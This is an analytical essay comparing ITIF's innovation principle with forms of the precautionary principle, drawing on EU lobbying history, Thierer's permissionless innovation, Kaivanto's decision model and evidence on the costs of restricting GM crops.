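# ITIF's innovation principle and the case against precautionary regulation of AI

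## The precautionary principle and what ITIF proposes instead

The innovation principle is a proposed rule for regulating new technology. A government that follows it presumes that innovations are beneficial and regulates case by case, only where the harm is more than minor and other remedies will not suffice. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, offers the rule as a replacement for the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay protection. The two principles differ on what to do while the evidence is uncertain, but mostly lead to the same decision once a product is known to be safe or dangerous.

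Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and led it for twenty years. In 2016 he urged the European Union to adopt the innovation principle. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, defined the principle and applied it to AI. McLaughlin was then a research assistant, and Castro was a vice president who ran ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which works on data and AI policy and has staff in Washington, London and Brussels (Center for Data Innovation, *About the Center*). Castro succeeded Atkinson as president on 4 May 2026 (ITIF 2026). Atkinson is now a senior fellow at ITIF (ITIF, *Robert D. Atkinson*), and McLaughlin is a former analyst there (ITIF, *Michael McLaughlin*).

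ITIF describes itself as nonpartisan and holds that policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". Companies, foundations and individuals fund it. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, and the Charles Koch Institute helped pay for the 2019 report. Many of these donors would gain from lighter regulation of AI, which is a reason to check ITIF's evidence carefully but does not show that its argument is wrong.

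### Three strengths of precaution

The precautionary principle entered German law in the 1970s and EU law two decades later, through the Maastricht Treaty. It now has more than twenty definitions, with very different requirements.

The mildest well-known form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It says that where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The rule does not cover minor or temporary damage, or measures that cost more than they are worth. States apply it "according to their capabilities", so poor countries are expected to do less than rich ones. Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof to anyone.

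In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American group, gathered scientists, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin, where they agreed on a stricter text. The *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious, and drops the condition about cost. It also shifts the burden of proof to the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public", but does not specify how much proof is enough.

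Under the strictest form of the precautionary principle, a government forbids an activity until scientific evidence shows that it will not cause damage, which is a higher standard of proof than a prosecutor must meet in a criminal trial.

Suppose some laboratory studies link a new pesticide to bee deaths and others find no link. A government that follows the Rio Declaration may restrict spraying near hives at once, provided the restriction is worth its cost. One that follows the Wingspread Statement requires the manufacturer to provide the evidence about the pesticide's effect on bees. Under the strictest form of the principle, the pesticide stays off the market until the manufacturer proves it will not harm bees, which field trials could not fully prove.

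ITIF defines the precautionary principle as the idea that if a technology may carry a risk of harm, those who propose it must prove that it will not, and that governments should limit its use "until proven safe". This definition combines Wingspread's burden of proof with a standard close to that of the strictest form. Most of ITIF's case against precaution depends on that combination. ITIF argues that innovators cannot prove a negative and that the public goes without useful products while they try, and its main example is genetically modified crops. Even if this case succeeds completely, it does not refute the Rio form, because a government that follows Rio asks whether a threat is serious and whether a measure against it is worth the money, without requiring proof of safety.

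The gap matters in Europe, ITIF's usual example of a precautionary jurisdiction. *Precaution and innovation*, a March 2020 review by the EU-funded research project RECIPES, found that 135 EU legal acts from 2000 to 2019 mention the precautionary principle by name. Few define it, and most of the acts still in force mention it only in their recitals or annexes. The EU Court of Justice treats precaution as a general principle of EU law and has consistently put health and the environment ahead of economic concerns. Yet in 2018 the pesticide maker BASF Agro won a case against the European Commission because the Commission had restricted a product without first assessing the impact. The judges found that this omission itself violated the precautionary principle. Requiring regulators to study the effects of their own restrictions is closer to Rio than to ITIF's definition. ITIF's description does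 fit some European regimes, including the one for pesticides, which producers need authorisation to sell.

### ITIF's definition, clause by clause

Castro and McLaughlin state the innovation principle in one dense paragraph of the 2019 report, which opens with the factual claim that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose risks that are "modest and not irreversible". ITIF concludes that government should clear the way for innovations and build guardrails where necessary. Because the claim is about innovations in general, it can justify a presumption about a new product when nothing specific is known about it, much as an insurer prices a new customer from the average. That justification weakens as people learn more about the product. The argument also relies heavily on mistakes being reversible, since a government that permits first and corrects later then loses little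 by waiting.

In the next clause, ITIF argues that market forces, tort law (which lets injured people sue for damages), existing statutes and "light-touch targeted interventions" can usually manage whatever risks remain. A company that sells a dangerous gadget loses customers, pays damages and may already be in breach of consumer law, so a new statute would often add cost but little protection. How far this holds depends on the harm, since tort law works best when the victim knows who caused the injury and the company can afford to pay for it.

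ITIF says explicitly that the principle does not ban regulation. It wants regulators to proceed case by case and act only when the potential harms are "more than minor" and there is a "reasonable expectation" that the other forces will not suffice. When regulators do act, in its view, they should design and enforce rules in the way that harms innovation least while still achieving the goal. ITIF also wants the law to focus on penalizing bad actors who cause harm rather than on rules that restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones.

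ITIF's definition leaves more room for precaution than its rhetoric suggests. Its threshold of harm, "more than minor," is lower than that of Rio's Principle 15, which refers to "serious or irreversible damage." ITIF is stricter about alternatives, since a regulator must first have grounds to think that markets, courts and existing law will fall short. But a regulator facing a grave, uncertain and poorly insured risk could satisfy both texts with a cheap, well-targeted safeguard.

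Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution makes sense for some technologies, "such as nuclear power", because the consequences of a mistake can be catastrophic. They do not list these technologies or give a test for identifying them, but their reasoning would cover any technology with a credible catastrophic failure. Part of the dispute over AI is therefore about whether AI could fail in that way, which is a question of fact. ITIF addressed it briefly in its 2019 report. Elon Musk had called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation; ITIF called him "completely wrong" and quoted two specialists who thought the scenario absurd, the robotics executive Max Versace and the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. Their opinions are some evidence, but they are not an estimate of the risk. A reader who rejects them can accept the whole innovation principle and still want precaution for the most capable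 systems.

### "Reasonable expectation" and "if they occur"

In the same report's summary, ITIF advises policymakers to "wait to craft targeted solutions for specific problems if they occur" instead of imposing "heavy-handed regulations" on AI to prevent hypothetical harms. This differs from the definition, in which the trigger for regulation is an expectation about potential harm rather than a problem that has already happened.

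For example, a small importer might sell an electric scooter whose battery overheats often enough in independent tests that engineers expect fires, though nobody has been hurt yet. The importer would go bankrupt before it paid any damages, so neither its reputation nor the courts will do much to restrain it. Under the summary, a regulator would have to wait for the first fire, whereas the definition allows it to set a battery standard now, because the harm is more than minor and there is good reason to think that the other remedies will fail.

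A charitable reader can narrow the gap. In the summary, ITIF objects to heavy-handed regulation of hypothetical harms, and perhaps a harm that engineers expect is no longer hypothetical. But ITIF does not draw that line. It defines neither "speculative" nor "reasonable expectation", and nearly all the disputed cases fall between a bare conjecture and an accident that has already happened. Elsewhere in the report, ITIF follows its definition rather than the summary. It calls it "completely legitimate" to regulate autonomous vehicles for safety, and it wants the federal road safety agency to set minimum performance requirements, which are ex ante rules because they bind a manufacturer before anyone has been injured.

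The common description of ITIF's position, that governments should regulate only demonstrated harms, therefore matches the summary but not the definition. As summarized, the innovation principle nearly reverses the strictest form of precaution, requiring proof of harm before governments regulate instead of proof of safety before a technology is used. It also conflicts with Rio, since it treats uncertainty as a reason to postpone regulation. The definition is easier to defend but much less distinctive, because many regulators who have never heard of the innovation principle would say they already work that way.

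### A phrase from Brussels

ITIF did not coin the term "innovation principle". In October 2013 the European Risk Forum, a Brussels body whose members were multinational companies and trade associations, proposed that the effect of every planned law on innovation "should be assessed and addressed". Twelve chief executives wrote to the presidents of the three main EU institutions that month to propose the idea, and 22 signed a second letter the following year. *The Innovation Principle* (Leonard 2016), a sympathetic account, reports that the companies behind the second letter spent €30 billion a year on innovation and employed 1.5 million people. In June 2015 the forum published a joint position with two larger business lobbies, BusinessEurope and the European Round Table of Industrialists. On the same day Carlos Moedas, the European commissioner for research, asked in a speech how to ensure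 that regulation rests on "an innovation principle as well as a precautionary principle".

The phrase soon appeared in official documents. In 2018 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, traced its spread using documents obtained under freedom of information law. The Commission's research department used the term in a staff working document of December 2015, with a footnote that cited only the industry position paper. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, endorsed it in May 2016. Some governments wanted to add a sentence saying that the precautionary principle kept its authority, but others objected, and the ministers settled on a footnote in which "the Council recalls the Precautionary Principle". In July 2017 the Commission added a research and innovation tool, number 21, to the handbook its officials use to prepare legislation.

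On 22 January 2016, Atkinson published *The EU’s innovation policy only fools itself* with the think tank Friends of Europe. He did not mention the Risk Forum, whose principle Leonard presents as a companion to precaution. Atkinson instead wrote of "replacing the precautionary principle with the innovation principle". He argued that research programmes could not make Europe a leader in innovation while its regulators stayed hostile to disruption.

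Atkinson expected the replacement to take time, so as a first step he proposed an Office of Innovation Review inside the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the new body that gives opinions on the Commission's draft impact assessments. The office would have some authority to push Commission departments either to promote innovation or to regulate in the way least damaging to it. It would also champion disruptive innovation within the Commission and resist pre-emptive regulation of emerging technologies. The Commission's tool, by contrast, is a set of questions for officials to answer. Castro and McLaughlin cited Atkinson's article three years later, alongside the work of Adam Thierer, the American proponent of permissionless innovation.

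### What the EU's innovation principle requires

The EU and ITIF therefore use the name "innovation principle" for two different rules. The EU's principle requires officials who draft a law to assess its effects on innovation and take them into account. It sets no default. Officials may still restrict the technology after the assessment, and the principle does not specify what to do with a product whose risks are still unknown or who should produce the missing evidence. ITIF's rule does set a default for such products, a presumption in favour of the innovator. RECIPES found that, as of March 2020, the EU's innovation principle appeared in no EU legislation and in no member state's legal order, though the drafts for Horizon Europe, the research funding programme, referred to it.

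The forum's original wording used the word "address", which could mean either acknowledging an effect on innovation or removing it. Under the second meaning, the principle comes close to a veto. The official versions avoid the word. According to a comparison by Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission's in-house think tank wrote that the impact should be "fully assessed", and the Council wrote that it "should be taken into account".

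Corporate Europe Observatory meant that comparison as proof of copying, but its main charge is about motive. The forum's members included British American Tobacco, Philip Morris, Chevron, Dow, BASF and Bayer, which had a direct interest in weaker rules on health and the environment. In March 2015 forum representatives told the Commission's research department that REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, stigmatised certain products and should trigger the innovation principle. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament added in *The “innovation principle” is a regulatory Trojan horse from the industry* (2018) that the chief executives' letter of 2013 had set out to "balance the precautionary principle", and that industry only later began to describe the idea as working within precaution. The Greens' practical fear was that lobbyists could invoke "innovation", which has no definition, against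 almost any protective measure before the draft reached elected politicians.

Defenders of the innovation principle reply that its wording asks only for a full count of costs. When a regulator keeps a harmless product off the market, the public loses the product's benefits, and nobody sees the loss. An assessment that omits this loss is incomplete even by the standards of the Rio Declaration, which refers to cost-effective measures. Leonard accordingly describes the aim as recognizing the need for both precaution and innovation. Dirk Hudig, who chaired the forum, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the forum's tobacco members had taken no part in launching or promoting the idea, although the group found British American Tobacco on the participant list for a 2017 meeting about it.

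The defenders have the stronger argument about the text, because a duty to consider an effect does not fix how much weight it should get. The documents are good evidence of what some of the sponsors hoped for, but much weaker evidence of what the tool has done, since the critics were writing less than two years after it appeared. Ulrich Eckelmann, a trade union leader, raised a better objection when he asked why there should not be "a quality jobs principle, or a social justice principle". A full assessment would include those effects too, and making a principle of just one effect suggests that it deserves more weight than the rest.

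None of this counts directly against ITIF, because Atkinson had publicly proposed pushing the precautionary principle aside. The campaigners accused the Risk Forum of hiding that aim behind talk of balance.

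## Permissionless innovation and the choice of a default

Under ITIF's principle, a government lets a new technology go ahead while the evidence about it is inconclusive. Permissionless innovation sets the same default, under which the law allows experiments with new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Adam Thierer, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, set out the rule in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) and expanded the book in a revised edition (2016).

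ITIF's 2019 report cites the book at least four times, on worst-case thinking, early American internet policy, bans and jobs. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, Thierer called the two rules different names for the same idea. The rules share a default, but they differ on when a government may act early and on what else it should do.

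### Thierer's rule and its exceptions

Thierer begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether the creators of a technology must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. He answers no, as a general rule. He places the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction in advance and says they must justify it with a benefit-cost analysis. He calls the rule an aspirational goal and "not an absolutist position".

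His main argument is about the benefits people lose, without noticing, when products never appear. One of his examples is Free World Dialup, an American start-up that offered free calls over the internet in the early 2000s. On its lawyers' advice, the company asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulation did not apply to it. The commission agreed, but took 18 months. Skype's founders, who were abroad and did not wait for American approval, gained a two-year head start, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story comes from the company's own former lawyer, and start-ups fail for many reasons, but it illustrates how a permission requirement can hurt even a firm that wins its case.

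Thierer also argues that trial and error produces knowledge that officials cannot get in advance. Rules written before a product's release may restrict harmless uses and still miss harms nobody foresaw.

Readers of the first edition asked when precaution does make sense, so Thierer added a section on the question in 2016. In a table there, he suggests that precaution might be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He thinks it generally does not make sense for harms that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial. He gives restrictions on owning uranium and bazookas as examples of justified precaution. He also finds the case for prudence easier to make for human cloning and genetic experiments on people.

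Thierer leaves it unclear whether a harm must have all five features. The sentence that introduces the table lists only four, omitting "highly probable". In his 2022 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he joined the conditions with "or" and added harms "directly threatening to life and limb". Precaution will almost never apply if a harm needs every feature, but it could cover a kitchen knife if one is enough. Thierer applies the later list narrowly. He thinks autonomous weapons meet the test and some police profiling algorithms may, but the vast majority of AI does not.

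### Where ITIF parts from Thierer

| | Permissionless innovation | ITIF's innovation principle |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Allow experiments | Presume innovations beneficial and allow them |
| Burden of proof | On anyone who wants a restriction in advance | On the regulator, by implication |
| Threshold for acting early | A compelling case of serious harm, with Thierer's list as a guide | A reasonable expectation of more than minor harm that other remedies will not prevent |
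| Preferred remedies | Education, social norms, self-regulation and lawsuits; new rules expire within two years unless legislators renew them | Markets, lawsuits and existing law, then targeted rules for each sector |
| Role of the state | Mostly restraint, plus public education | Safety standards, pilot programmes and help for displaced workers |

As written, the two positions differ most on how severe a harm must be to justify early regulation. Many harms are more than minor but not serious or catastrophic, and ITIF would let a regulator act early on these if markets and courts were likely to fail.

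Thierer and ITIF also differ on what the state should do. Castro and McLaughlin end their ITIF report by refusing to replace precaution with "naïve Pollyannaism or libertarianism". They want governments to promote AI actively, for instance by running trials of it in public services. Both Thierer and ITIF expect automation to create more work than it destroys, but Thierer relies mainly on people's ability to adapt. ITIF recommends "flexicurity", a Scandinavian policy under which firms may lay off workers and the state helps those workers find new jobs.

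ITIF is less cautious than Thierer about lethal autonomous weapons, however. Its 2019 report lists a ban on them among eleven unwise policies, partly because American defence agencies have long paid for research that civilian industry later used. Thierer accepts precaution for these weapons.

### Driverless cars

Road crashes kill more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, and Thierer cites an estimate that driver error is the main cause of over 90 percent of them. If driverless cars are safer, delaying them leads to more deaths. Thierer would rely on manufacturers' concern for their reputations and on product liability law to deal with the cars' remaining defects. Under that law, injured people can sue over a faulty design or a missing warning. He warned that a bill in Congress to set federal standards for protecting cars from hacking could slow adoption.

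ITIF favours federal safety standards for self-driving cars and would judge the cars against human drivers, since no car will ever be perfectly safe. It opposes a 2018 Minnesota bill to ban self-driving cars until they are proven safe, and New York's rule that companies pay for state police to supervise their tests. It calls California's approach more logical, although the state required a driver behind the wheel during testing until 2018.

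Suppose a manufacturer's car drives well by day but worse than an average person at night. A federal standard of the kind ITIF wants would bar the manufacturer from selling it for night driving. Thierer's approach would allow the sale and leave the courts to award damages after crashes. The threat of damages might persuade the company to hold the car back, but only if it knew of the fault and expected victims to be able to prove it. ITIF's approach better protects the people who would be hurt first, but a standard can outlast the technology it was written for. ITIF itself complains about a 2013 Washington, D.C., law that requires a licensed driver in the front seat.

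### Catastrophes that probably will not happen

If "highly probable" is a requirement, Thierer's table excludes harms that would be catastrophic but are unlikely. That requirement is hard to reconcile with his own examples, since he approves of restricting uranium purchases even though very few buyers could build a weapon with it. ITIF makes its exception for nuclear power because of how bad an accident could be, without asking whether one is likely.

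The table makes more sense as a list of factors to weigh together, so that a severe enough harm can justify precaution even if it is unlikely. Thierer supports this reading when he cites legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle", which reserves precaution for the worst cases, and when he asks regulators to weigh probabilities against costs. But he does not say how much worse a harm must be to offset a low probability. The requirement that harm be immediate raises a similar problem, because some serious harms build up slowly and are hard to reverse by the time they become obvious.

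### Is it a false choice?

In *Governing Philosophies in Technology Policy* (2021), Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir object to setting innovation against precaution. They argue that some policymakers in the United States and Britain present precaution as hostility to technology in order to advance a libertarian agenda. According to a summary by the Emotional AI Lab, *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, their counterexample is the EU's draft AI law, which banned a few uses, such as systems that manipulate people subliminally in harmful ways, but relied on voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk ones. Rosner and Bakir conclude that a government can have both innovation and precautionary regulation.

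Thierer, on the other side of the debate, provides some of the evidence for their view. He places four responses to risk on a continuum: prohibition, regulation in advance, education and labelling, and adaptation. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he conceded that the precautionary principle is not always as rigid as critics suggest. *The innovation governance dilemma* (2020), a comparison of four approaches in the journal *Technology in Society*, also found more similarities than differences between permissionless innovation and "responsible innovation", which builds safeguards into a product before release.

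Thierer replies that a default is unavoidable. In a March 2023 study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, he wrote that policymakers must choose between precaution and permissionless innovation as the general default for most algorithmic systems. He is right about any single product. While the evidence is missing, a company either may sell the product, perhaps under conditions, or may not, and a government that postpones the decision has in practice allowed the sale. But it does not follow that most algorithms need the same default. Governments already require approval for new medicines but not for new novels. The EU draft similarly chose a default for each kind of AI use. Rosner and Bakir's example does not provide a method for deciding which default a given use should get.

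### Kaivanto's model

Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, offers such a method in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025). A regulator can make two mistakes: wrongful restriction of a harmless technology (a false positive, or type I error) and wrongful permission of a harmful one (a false negative, or type II error). While the evidence is imperfect, no policy rules out both, so Kaivanto looks for the policy with the lowest expected loss. The mathematics comes from signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise.

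Evidence enters the model as a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if the product is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the product is harmless. A ratio above 1 points towards harm and a ratio below 1 towards safety, while a ratio of exactly 1 is uninformative. The regulator should restrict when

likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of wrongful restriction / cost of wrongful permission]

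The probabilities in the first bracket are those the regulator holds before seeing the evidence. Each cost in the second bracket is the extra loss from a mistake compared with the right decision. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, by which the odds of harm after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Restriction is worthwhile when the new odds, multiplied by the cost of wrongly permitting, exceed the cost of wrongly restricting.

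In a hypothetical example, a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, so the first bracket is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is also 9, and the regulator permits the product unless the evidence is more than nine times as probable for a harmful product as for a harmless one. If wrongful permission is 1,000 times worse than wrongful restriction, the threshold falls to 0.009, and almost any evidence justifies restriction, including most evidence that the product is safe.

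If 80 percent of harmful products and 5 percent of harmless ones fail a safety test, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. A pass has a ratio of 20/95, or about 0.21.

| Cost of wrongful permission, relative to wrongful restriction | Threshold | If the product fails | If the product passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 18 | Permit | Permit |
| The same | 9 | Restrict | Permit |
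| 1,000 times as much | 0.009 | Restrict | Restrict |

The test affects the decision only in the middle row, which with these numbers applies when wrongful permission is between about 0.56 and 43 times as bad as wrongful restriction. The better the test, the wider this range. With no evidence, the range shrinks to a single ratio of 9, and the regulator permits the product below that ratio and restricts it above.

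Kaivanto identifies the two outer rows with mild forms of the two principles. The bottom row matches the Rio Declaration. The top row is a mild innovation principle, under which a government does not wait for certainty before it allows a product. In between, it pays to gather evidence first. A regulator can therefore follow both principles without contradiction, applying each where the costs call for it. (In Kaivanto's full model stronger evidence is always possible, so the regulator must also decide how small a chance of a surprise to ignore.)

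In this model, whether the regulator should take precautions before the test depends on the precaution, because each has different costs. Suppose that banning a harmless product would cost as much as failing to ban a harmful one. Suppose also that a warning label would cost a hundredth as much as the ban if the product proved harmless, but would prevent half the damage if it proved harmful. The cost ratio for the label is then 50, which is above the threshold of 43, so the regulator should require the label at once and wait for the test before deciding on the ban.

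A restriction can also cause harm. When governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the substitutes turned out to be toxic to laboratory animals. Kaivanto counts such side effects among the harms of restricting, which makes immediate restriction harder to justify. But an irreversible harm removes the chance to learn more and then choose again, and Kaivanto adds that loss to the harm of wrongly permitting an activity.

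Supervised trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, fit the middle of the range. A regulator collects evidence while limiting how long and how widely a company can use a product, which reduces the harm if allowing it was a mistake. Kaivanto doubts that this works for general-purpose AI, whose possible uses are too many to list.

The formula also resolves the question that Thierer's table left open. "Highly probable" concerns only the first bracket. If a product has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, that bracket is 999, and without further evidence a regulator should restrict the product only if wrongful permission would be more than 999 times as bad as wrongful restriction. A low probability makes this condition hard to meet, which weakens the case for precaution, but a large enough disaster would still meet it.

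### Is ITIF's principle a mirror image of extreme precaution?

Kaivanto describes ITIF's principle as the mirror image of the strictest form of precaution, citing ITIF's call to "thoroughly reject" the precautionary principle, its claim that speculative concerns should not hold back concrete benefits, and its use of Thierer's work. In Kaivanto's model, the most extreme versions of both principles rest on "protected values", which people refuse to trade away for anything. Someone who holds such a value treats one of the two mistakes as infinitely bad, so no evidence about the other can matter.

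ITIF's definition does not fit that description. A true mirror image would allow every product until science proved it harmful. ITIF allows case-by-case regulation without such proof and accepts precaution for nuclear power, which it could not do if it considered wrongful restriction infinitely harmful.

ITIF's reasoning fits the formula well. ITIF claims that the overwhelming majority of innovations are beneficial, which makes the first bracket large. It also claims that their risks are modest and reversible, so wrongly permitting one does little harm and the second bracket is large too. The threshold is therefore high for a typical product, and lower for any product about which either claim is false.

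Kaivanto's label better suits the summary of the 2019 report, which advises waiting for problems to occur. The definition is still stronger than Kaivanto's mild innovation principle, which does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. The definition's closest counterpart is the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden on the innovator instead of the regulator and is similarly vague about how much proof is enough.

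### Whose numbers?

The formula requires a probability of harm, the losses from each kind of mistake, and a judgment about how reliable the evidence is. Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups dispute all of these, and he offers the model as a way to structure reasoning without promising exact estimates.

Better science can settle some of the disagreement, but only among people who trust it. Suppose two groups both put the chance of harm at 10 percent and neither believes the available studies. One thinks wrongful permission would be five times as bad as wrongful restriction, and the other thinks it would be twenty times as bad. At that chance of harm, the formula favors restriction when the ratio is above nine. Both groups therefore apply it correctly when the first demands that the government allow the product and the second demands a restriction. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarization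 over AI wherever the public loses confidence in research on its risks.

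## The evidence from GM crops and European digital rules

The historical argument for the innovation principle has three premises: precaution restricted technologies that proved safe, the restrictions caused deaths and slowed growth, and AI resembles those technologies. ITIF draws its evidence for the first two premises mainly from genetically modified (GM) crops and European rules for digital companies.

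### Why governments restricted GM crops

Breeders make GM plants in the laboratory by inserting genes, often from another species. Most of those on sale either resist insects, thanks to a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), or survive a weedkiller. ITIF reports a "virtually unanimous scientific consensus" that such organisms are "perfectly safe", citing a guide it published. No study could show perfect safety, and ITIF makes this point when regulators ask for such proof, but there is strong evidence that the crops are safe in the ordinary sense. Three American agencies have judged GM foods safe to eat, according to Purdue University's *Model predicts elimination of GMO crops would cause hike in greenhouse gas* (2016). Purnhagen and Wesseler (2025), in *Precaution and the Precautionary Principle*, found no concrete reports of irreversible harm from releasing GM crops.

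Showing that precaution caused the restrictions is harder. The clearest case comes from the Philippines, where Greenpeace sued in 2012 to stop field trials of an insect-resistant eggplant. An appeals court ruled against the trials because nobody could declare them safe "with full scientific certainty". That standard is the strictest form of the precautionary principle, and Giddings, Atkinson and Wu (2016), in *Suppressing Growth*, a report for ITIF, rightly call it impossible to meet. The Philippine Supreme Court upheld the ruling, then reversed itself in July 2016 because the trials had already ended.

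Other governments had different reasons. Uganda refused trials of Bt cotton and corn in 2000 partly because it had no national biosafety policy. Giddings and colleagues themselves put much of the blame on trade, since African governments feared losing European customers and aid. In Thailand, a French importer told officials that French buyers would stop buying all Thai rice if they approved any GM crop. A government that bans a crop to keep its customers would do so even if it were certain the crop was safe. The indirect cause may still be European precaution, but it may also be European shoppers' tastes.

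Even in Europe, precaution is not the only motive for restricting GM crops. Atkinson wrote in 2016 that the EU limits improved crops on the assumption that higher yields will put farmers out of work, which is a worry about a benefit of the crops and has little to do with scientific uncertainty. Purnhagen and Wesseler attribute part of the EU's strictness to competition between interest groups. They also note that the United States and Canada regulate GM products before release, although neither country's rules mention the precautionary principle. A comparison of Europe with North America is therefore between two systems that both regulate before release.

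### What the delays cost

ITIF's claim that GM crops could have saved thousands of African lives rests on *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), in which Wesseler, Smart and colleagues modelled delays to insect-resistant cowpea in Benin, Niger and Nigeria, insect-resistant corn in Kenya and disease-resistant cooking bananas in Uganda. They took yield gains from earlier studies, 12.5 percent for cowpea and about 20 percent for bananas, and in the main scenario assumed that adoption would rise to a maximum of 40 percent over 20 years. They converted the extra harvest into calories, estimated how many fewer children would be stunted as a result, and valued each case avoided at $1,000.

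On these assumptions, a one-year delay to the cowpea costs Nigeria $33 million to $46 million and results in 100 to 3,000 deaths. Kenya could "theoretically" have saved 440 to 4,000 lives by adopting the corn in 2006, and Uganda 500 to 5,500 by introducing the banana in 2007. The ranges are wide partly because the link between food and stunting is uncertain. For Kenya, the reduced stunting from approval a year earlier is worth $31 million by one method and $3 million by another. The low estimates for Kenya and Uganda add up to 940 deaths, so "thousands" describes the middle and top of the range.

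The Ugandan estimate also starts from too early a date, 2007, when field trials of the banana began. Wesseler and colleagues note that seed companies in South Africa needed about nine years to identify and multiply suitable corn varieties, and call this usual in plant breeding. At that pace, Ugandan farmers probably would not have had the banana before 2016, even with a fully cooperative regulator. The Kenyan date is better founded, since the project developing the corn had planned to reach farmers in 2006.

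Nigeria allowed the cowpea in 2019, according to *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide*. A later review, *Genetically modified crops in Africa*, puts the increase in yields at about 20 percent, more than the 12.5 percent in the model. This supports the agricultural half of the calculation but does not test whether bigger harvests lead to fewer deaths.

For its claims about food prices and emissions, ITIF cites Harry Mahaffey, Farzad Taheripour and Wallace Tyner, who simulated a worldwide ban on GM corn, soybeans and cotton in 2016. Their model of the world economy used 2011 prices and yields and accounted for how a change in one sector affects the others. In the simulation, food prices rose by 0.27 to 2.2 percent, depending on the region, and total losses reached $9.75 billion. Farmers cleared 3.1 million hectares of new cropland, which released the equivalent of 0.92 billion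 tons of carbon dioxide. The United States gained from the ban despite being the largest grower of GM crops, because it exports food and food became more expensive.

No government has proposed such a ban, and most of the losses in the simulation come from taking GM seed away from farmers who already use it. The losses from existing restrictions are closer to the gains in a second scenario, in which countries that already grow GM crops catch up with American adoption rates. According to Purdue University, that would cut emissions by 0.2 billion tons and free 0.8 million hectares, about a quarter of the ban's effect on land. But this scenario leaves out countries that grow no GM crops.

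ITIF's largest estimate on the subject, by Giddings and colleagues, is that restrictions could cost low- and lower-middle-income countries up to $1.5 trillion by 2050. They calculated this by simple multiplication. For example, African countries that did not grow GM crops produced $1.01 billion of cotton in 2013. If 70 percent of it had been GM, the worldwide average that year, and GM seed raised yields by 22 percent, the harvest would have been worth $156 million more. Adding corn and soybeans brings the total gain for 2013 to $984 million.

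They applied the same yield gain to every crop for the decades to 2050 and assumed that GM varieties would make up as much as 80 percent of all planting. But no company had yet commercialised GM rice, wheat or sorghum, and the three crops in the African calculation made up only about 9 percent of the continent's farm output. Most of the $1.5 trillion therefore comes from seeds that did not exist. They also held prices constant, although much larger harvests would lower them, and counted gross output without subtracting the cost of the seed.

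The 22 percent yield gain comes from Klümper and Qaim's 2014 review, which pooled farm surveys and field trials from around the world and also found that GM crops raised farmers' profits by 68 percent (summarised in Han, 2026, *GM Crops and Trade Policies*). Early adopters may be better farmers than average, so these results may not carry over to a whole country.

Hansen and Wingender (2023), in *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, avoid much of that problem by using national yields. They compare crops that have GM versions with crops that do not, in countries with and without access to the seed, before and after it became available. Good weather or better roads in one country would raise yields of both kinds of crop, so the comparison largely removes their effect. Hansen and Wingender find that GM crops raised yields, especially in poor countries, and estimate that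 without them the world would have needed 3.4 percent more cropland to produce its 2019 output. They also calculate that bans have limited the global gain to a third of its potential.

That last figure still relies on a projection, since nobody has observed the harvests that the bans prevented. But it supports ITIF's case better than the studies ITIF cited in 2019, because it starts from measured effects on whole countries. The restrictions very probably deprived poor countries of a good deal of food, though the number of deaths remains a guess.

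### Was waiting reasonable at the time?

A restriction can be a sensible decision even if the product later turns out to be safe, just as fire insurance is sensible for a house that never burns down. Purnhagen and Wesseler set out the reasoning with a two-period model. A government can approve a crop now, at a one-off cost I, and receive a known benefit B₀ this period. Next period the annual benefit will be high with probability q, or low (B_low), perhaps because the crop has done lasting damage. If the government waits one period it learns which, and can then decide. With β as the discount factor, the value today of one dollar next period, waiting is better when

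B_low < [I × (1 − qβ) − B₀] / [(1 − q) × β]

If a crop costs $100 million to introduce and yields $110 million in the current period, with a 90 percent chance of a good outcome and a discount factor of 0.95, the right-hand side is about −1,005. Waiting is better only if the bad outcome would mean a loss of more than about $1 billion, ten times the cost of introducing the crop. The size of the good outcome does not appear in the formula, because a government that waits can still get that benefit later. Economists call this the "bad news principle".

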